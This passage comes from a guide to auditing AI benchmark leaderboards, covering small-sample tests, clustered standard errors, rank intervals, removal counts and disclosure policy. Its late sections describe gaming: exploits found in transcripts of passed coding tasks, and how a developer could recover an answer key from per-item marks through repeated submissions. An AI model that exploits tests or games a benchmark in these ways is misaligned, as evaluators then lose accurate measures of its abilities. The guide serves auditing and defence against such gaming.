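
The formulas also rely on a normal approximation that works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the approximation for fewer than a few hundred items, because it usually makes results look much more certain than they are. Suppose A alone solves five of 30 items and B alone solves none. The formula gives an interval from 3 to 30 points, which excludes zero. But if the systems were equally good, each of the five items would be a coin toss, and all five would go to the same system one time in 16. On small pass/fail tests, an auditor should use this coin-toss calculation. For the 17 and 10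 items in the first example, it gives a 25 percent chance of a split at least that uneven if the systems were equally good.

An auditor can also work out whether a test was large enough to settle the question. To detect a true lead of δ four times out of five, it needs about

n = 7.85v / δ²

items, where v is the variance of the differences. Detecting the 7-point lead in the first example would take about 425 items. Miller calculates that a 3-point difference takes 969 questions and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. His assumptions actually imply a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, which lowers the number to 727. But they also leave out the randomness in a model's answers. With one pass/fail answer per question, the same example would need about 3,600.

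### Related items

Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions, because a system that misreads the passage may miss all of them. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²)

where c runs over the groups. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. For this reason, Miller considers the intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report too narrow.

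Grouping could change the conclusion of the second example. If the 10,000 items came in groups of ten and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. The interval would then run from −0.1 to 4.1 points, which includes zero.

### Why repeated runs do not measure uncertainty over items

Running a test again shows how much a system's answers to the same questions vary. It provides no information about how the system would do on different questions. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If each item gets K answers, the variance of a system's score is

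(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance of the system's true pass rate across items and W is the average variance of its answers to one item. More runs reduce only the second term. The table applies the formula to 100 items whose true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6.

| Runs | Standard error based only on variation between runs | Standard error that includes the choice of items |
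|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 points |

An evaluator who ran this test 100 times and reported an error of 0.4 points would understate by a factor of seven the uncertainty about new questions. This mistake is even easier to make when a system always gives the same answer. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero removes all variation between runs but triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 items, every run would produce the same score, but the standard error of that score would be 5 points.

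The auditor should average the runs for each item first, then calculate the standard error across items. Anthropic, where Miller works, notes that the open-source evaluation framework Inspect does this correctly. Repeated runs are still useful because they make the score more precise and measure variation from sources such as hardware and the test environment, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists among the causes of unstable results.

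### Intervals for ranks

With more than two systems, testing every pair separately produces false positives. Twelve equally good systems make 66 pairs, and at the 5% significance level about three would appear to differ by chance.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, solve this by calculating intervals for one competitor's lead over every rival, wide enough to be right about all of them at once 95 percent of the time. They then count the rivals that are clearly better, N⁻, and those that are clearly worse, N⁺. Among p competitors, the rank lies between

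N⁻ + 1 and p − N⁺

Their example ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life, and Trenton comes third. Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, but Gordon and Jordan could each be above or below it, so Trenton's rank interval is 2 to 4.

To set the width of the intervals, a computer draws random errors with the same variances and correlations as the real scores. In each draw it records the largest error in any lead, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these values replaces the usual 1.96. The free software *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does this calculation. For 12 independent and equally precise scores, the replacement is about 2.7 for the rank of one system and 3.3 for all 12 ranks at once. A buyer who wants to know which systems could be first can use a third version, which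 lists every system that the data do not rule out of the top places.

Ignoring this uncertainty can lead to bad decisions. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods in the top third for estimated upward mobility. The chosen neighbourhoods did not have significantly higher mobility than the others, so the families may have moved for a difference that was mostly noise.

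A simpler method is to bootstrap the ranks, ranking the systems again on each resample and reporting the middle 95 percent of each system's ranks. This is unreliable when systems are nearly equal, because it treats the observed gaps between them as real. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards and counted how often 95 percent intervals contained the true rank. If three systems tied for fourth to sixth place, an interval counted as right only if it contained all three places. The bootstrap did fine without ties, but with ties it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for their method, which counts significant differences between systems.

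The bootstrap is still useful for the lead when the scoring formula is complicated, provided that each resample uses the same items for both systems and keeps grouped items together. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of LLMs, resamples items within each dataset and then averages over the datasets. It reports how many neighbouring models have non-overlapping intervals and how many models cannot be separated from the leader. Checking for overlap is simple but misses some real differences. If two scores have the same standard error, s, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.9s. A direct test of the difference needs a gap of 2.8s, or 2.0s if the systems' marks on the same items have a correlation of 0.5.

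### What counts as one observation

The width of a rank interval depends on what the auditor treats as a separate observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 results per model. All the models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every result as a separate observation, but when they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could be fourth. On virology questions alone, nearly all the models were level.

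The subject-level intervals are more useful to someone who wants to use a model in a field that MMLU doesn't cover. The narrow intervals mostly show that the ranking is certain on these particular questions.

Predicting a model's rank on a new task is harder still. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* does this by taking the model's rank interval on each existing task, sorting the lower and upper ends, and cutting off the most extreme ones. With N existing tasks, the guaranteed probability that the resulting interval contains the new rank is at most 1 − 2/(N + 1), unless the interval includes every possible rank. This limit applies even if the ranks on the existing tasks are known exactly. A 95 percent guarantee therefore takes at least 39 tasks, and a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks can offer at most 71 percent. The guarantee also requires the new task to resemble the existing ones.

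An audit that covers only the overall ranking on a preference leaderboard would miss how the order and its uncertainty vary with the prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets each model's Bradley–Terry score vary with the prompt. In an example with five models from Chatbot Arena, the order changed as prompts became longer, and the rank intervals widened until the votes no longer supported any order among several of the models.

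### Removal count and weight shares

To find the removal count, the auditor sorts the differences and deletes from the top, as for any average. On a preference leaderboard, the auditor instead estimates each vote's influence and refits the scores after the deletions. The table compares the two examples.

| | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only A solves / only B solves | 17 / 10 | 1,700 / 1,500 |
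| Lead | 7 points | 2 points |
| Standard error | 5.2 points | 0.57 points |
| 95 percent interval | −3 to 17 points | 0.9 to 3.1 points |
| Removal count | 8 | 201 |
| Share of items removed | 8% | 2.01% |

Reversing the first lead, which is not significant, requires removing 8 percent of the items, while removing 2 percent is enough to reverse the second, which is highly significant. Significance depends on the lead divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the test grows. On a pass/fail test, the share of items to remove is the lead plus one item, however precisely the evaluator has measured the lead.

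The second ranking is more trustworthy for someone who expects to use the systems on similar questions. A is very probably better there, though only slightly. But an evaluator could easily reverse the order by leaving out a topic that makes up a few percent of the test. Dropping 201 items at random, by contrast, would reduce A's lead by only about four items. In the first example, a new set of 100 items could easily put B ahead, even though the removal count is 8.

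A statistically significant lead can also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the lead exceeds it. If a buyer ignores differences below 1 point, the second lead narrowly fails this test, because its interval starts at 0.9.

The auditor then calculates how much of the score comes from the items with the largest shares. In a weighted average S, the share of item i is wᵢxᵢ/S. In a harmonic mean, it is 1/xᵢ divided by the sum of all the reciprocals. Any ten of the items that A solved account for 15 percent of its score in the first example and 0.14 percent in the second. There is no accepted limit, but shares far above these, where all solved items count equally, are a warning. In SWE-fficiency, for example, ten tasks accounted for more than half of the weight.

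### Reading the items

When the score differences between two systems vary in size from item to item, the auditor should start with the items that contribute most to the lead. On a pass/fail test, every item that only A solved contributes the same amount, so the program's choice of which eight to delete is arbitrary. The auditor should read all 27 items that separate the systems in the first example, and a random sample of each system's wins in the second. Reading only A's wins would find faults that favour A and miss those that favour B. Hiding which system solved which item until the auditor has judged them all also helps.

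In the second example, A loses its lead if more than 11.8 percent of its 1,700 wins are faulty and none of B's are. If 10 percent are faulty on both sides, the lead shrinks from 200 items to 180. Checking a sample of 200 wins from each side gives the percentage of faulty wins to within about 4 or 5 percentage points.

Publishers' own checks are less informative about a ranking. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for understanding footage from fixed cameras, reports that a second expert reviewed all the initial annotations and accepted 98 percent of them at the first pass. That is a good sign for the scores, but errors like those in the other 2 percent could still affect the ranking if any remain among the few items that separate two systems.

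The auditor should also remove whole topics, one at a time, which is a more realistic test than deleting scattered items. If nine of A's 17 wins come from one topic, and none of B's ten do, removing it puts B ahead by ten wins to eight.

### Other formulas and settings

The auditor next recalculates the scores with different averaging methods and weights. For example, a program can draw 10,000 sets of weights within five points of the published ones and count how often the leader changes. The auditor should list these alternatives before looking at the results and report all of them, because someone who tries enough formulas will find one that reverses the order of almost any two close scores.

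*Benchmark Health Index* tests how much its ranking depends on the smallest gap that counts as a difference, which it sets at 2 percent of the score range. At thresholds between 0.5 and 5 percent, nine or ten of its top ten benchmarks stayed in place, and the Spearman correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.958. This supports the choice of threshold. But because the index uses only scores that companies have published, the test cannot show whether they withheld their worst results.

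Repeating the test under other settings requires access to the systems and can be expensive. It is most useful for finding the share of settings in which each pair of systems changes order, as in the comparison of 26 settings for multiple-choice questions. In Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU data, the ranking looked stable across prompts, but they averaged over 100 wordings. If the lead varies by 5 points between wordings, its average over 100 varies by only 0.5, so a ranking based on a single prompt is less stable.

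### Signs of gaming

Fresh items show whether a lead depends on the old ones. The auditor runs both systems on the new items and subtracts the new lead from the old one, which cancels any difference in difficulty that affects both systems equally. The standard error of the change is

√(SE_old² + SE_new²)

In the second example, A's lead on 1,000 new items would have a standard error of 1.8 points. The lead would have to drop by at least 3.7 points for the change to be significant, but the original lead is only 2 points. Even if the lead disappeared on the new items, it would take about 4,400 of them to show that the drop was more than chance.

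For tests in which systems write code or use a computer, the auditor should also read a random sample of transcripts from passed items. If a sample of 100 of A's 7,000 passes contains no exploits, then at 95 percent confidence up to about 207 of the passes (about 3 percent) could still be exploits, which is slightly more than A's lead. With 300 clean transcripts, the limit falls to about 70.

The auditor also has to ask the company, or the organisation that ran the test, for the number of variants the company tried, N. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of a chance result by N. For the second example, that probability is about 0.04 percent with one variant and at most 1.1 percent with 27, so the lead is still significant. A lead of two standard errors would not be significant after correcting for even two variants. If nobody will give a number, the auditor should report the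 significance of the lead as unknown.

### What changes for a scorecard

A standard error across the indicators on a safety scorecard has little meaning, because the indicators are not a sample from a large population of similar ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from the reviewers and the evidence. The auditor can still recompute the grades, calculate the weight shares, and leave out each indicator, domain and reviewer in turn.

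With individual reviewers' grades, the auditor could also test whether the reviewers agree that one company is ahead. Suppose their estimates of the lead have a standard deviation of half a grade. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average lead would then be about plus or minus half a grade with seven reviewers and plus or minus 1.2 grades with three. Publishers who promise reviewers confidentiality could still release the grades under code numbers, although colleagues might guess who gave them.

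An auditor can check indicators that reward published policies against evidence from outside the company's documents, such as an incident record or an interview with a former employee. This evidence serves the same purpose as fresh items in a benchmark audit. If it contradicts the documents and the company's grade depends mostly on them, the company's rank is weak evidence of safe practice.

### When the publisher withholds item results

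If a reader knows only that A scored 67 of 100 and B scored 60, they can usually work out the removal count from the lead, but not how certain the lead is. The lead is 2.7 standard errors if A solved everything B solved plus seven more items, but 0.8 if A alone solved 40 items and B alone solved 33. The usual unpaired formula gives a cautious estimate between these, as long as the systems tend to solve the same items. The two scores also don't show grouping, faults, exploits or the weight of single items in a harmonic mean.

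Publishers have reasons to withhold items, since whatever helps an auditor can also help a developer who wants to game the test.

| Released | What outsiders can check in addition | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores | Removal count on a pass/fail test | Slow feedback from repeated submissions |
| Number of items that only one system solved, for each pair | Standard errors and rank intervals, if the items are unrelated | Almost nothing more |
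| Marks on each item, without the text | Effects of grouping, weights and other averages | Fast feedback about the answers |
| Questions, without the answer key | Topics and unclear wording | Practice material |
| Questions, answers and outputs | Faulty items and exploits | The answers, and any exploits that worked |

The second row is useful to an auditor and requires little disclosure. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so the publisher would have to release only 132 numbers, none of which refers to a particular item. Miller similarly recommends that reports include the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between two systems' marks.

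If developers have seen the questions and can submit again, publishing a mark for every item can let them work out the answer key and use it in a later submission. Working out the key to a yes/no test takes one submission, compared with about one per question when only the total score is published. A test with four options per question takes three, because the developer can answer A throughout, then B, then C. The publisher can prevent this by releasing item marks only after that version of the test has closed.

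Bhat and colleagues chose the option in the fourth row for VANTAGE-Bench. They published the images, videos and test software but held back the answers, and the licence allows use only for evaluation. Outsiders can look for ambiguous questions and run new models, but they cannot check the answer key. A developer could still break the licence by labelling the public videos and training on them.

Releasing results for each question carries much less risk when the benchmark is already public. MMLU's questions had been available for years when another research group released the results of 15 models on each question under 100 prompts. That release let Neuhof and Benjamini do their analysis without running any models.

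For a secret test, a publisher could release a random tenth of the items in full and retire them. In the second example, that would give auditors about 170 of A's wins and 150 of B's, enough to estimate the share of faulty items in each group to within about 5 percentage points. To keep the publisher from picking the cleanest items, someone else should draw the sample from a list the publisher fixed before testing any system.
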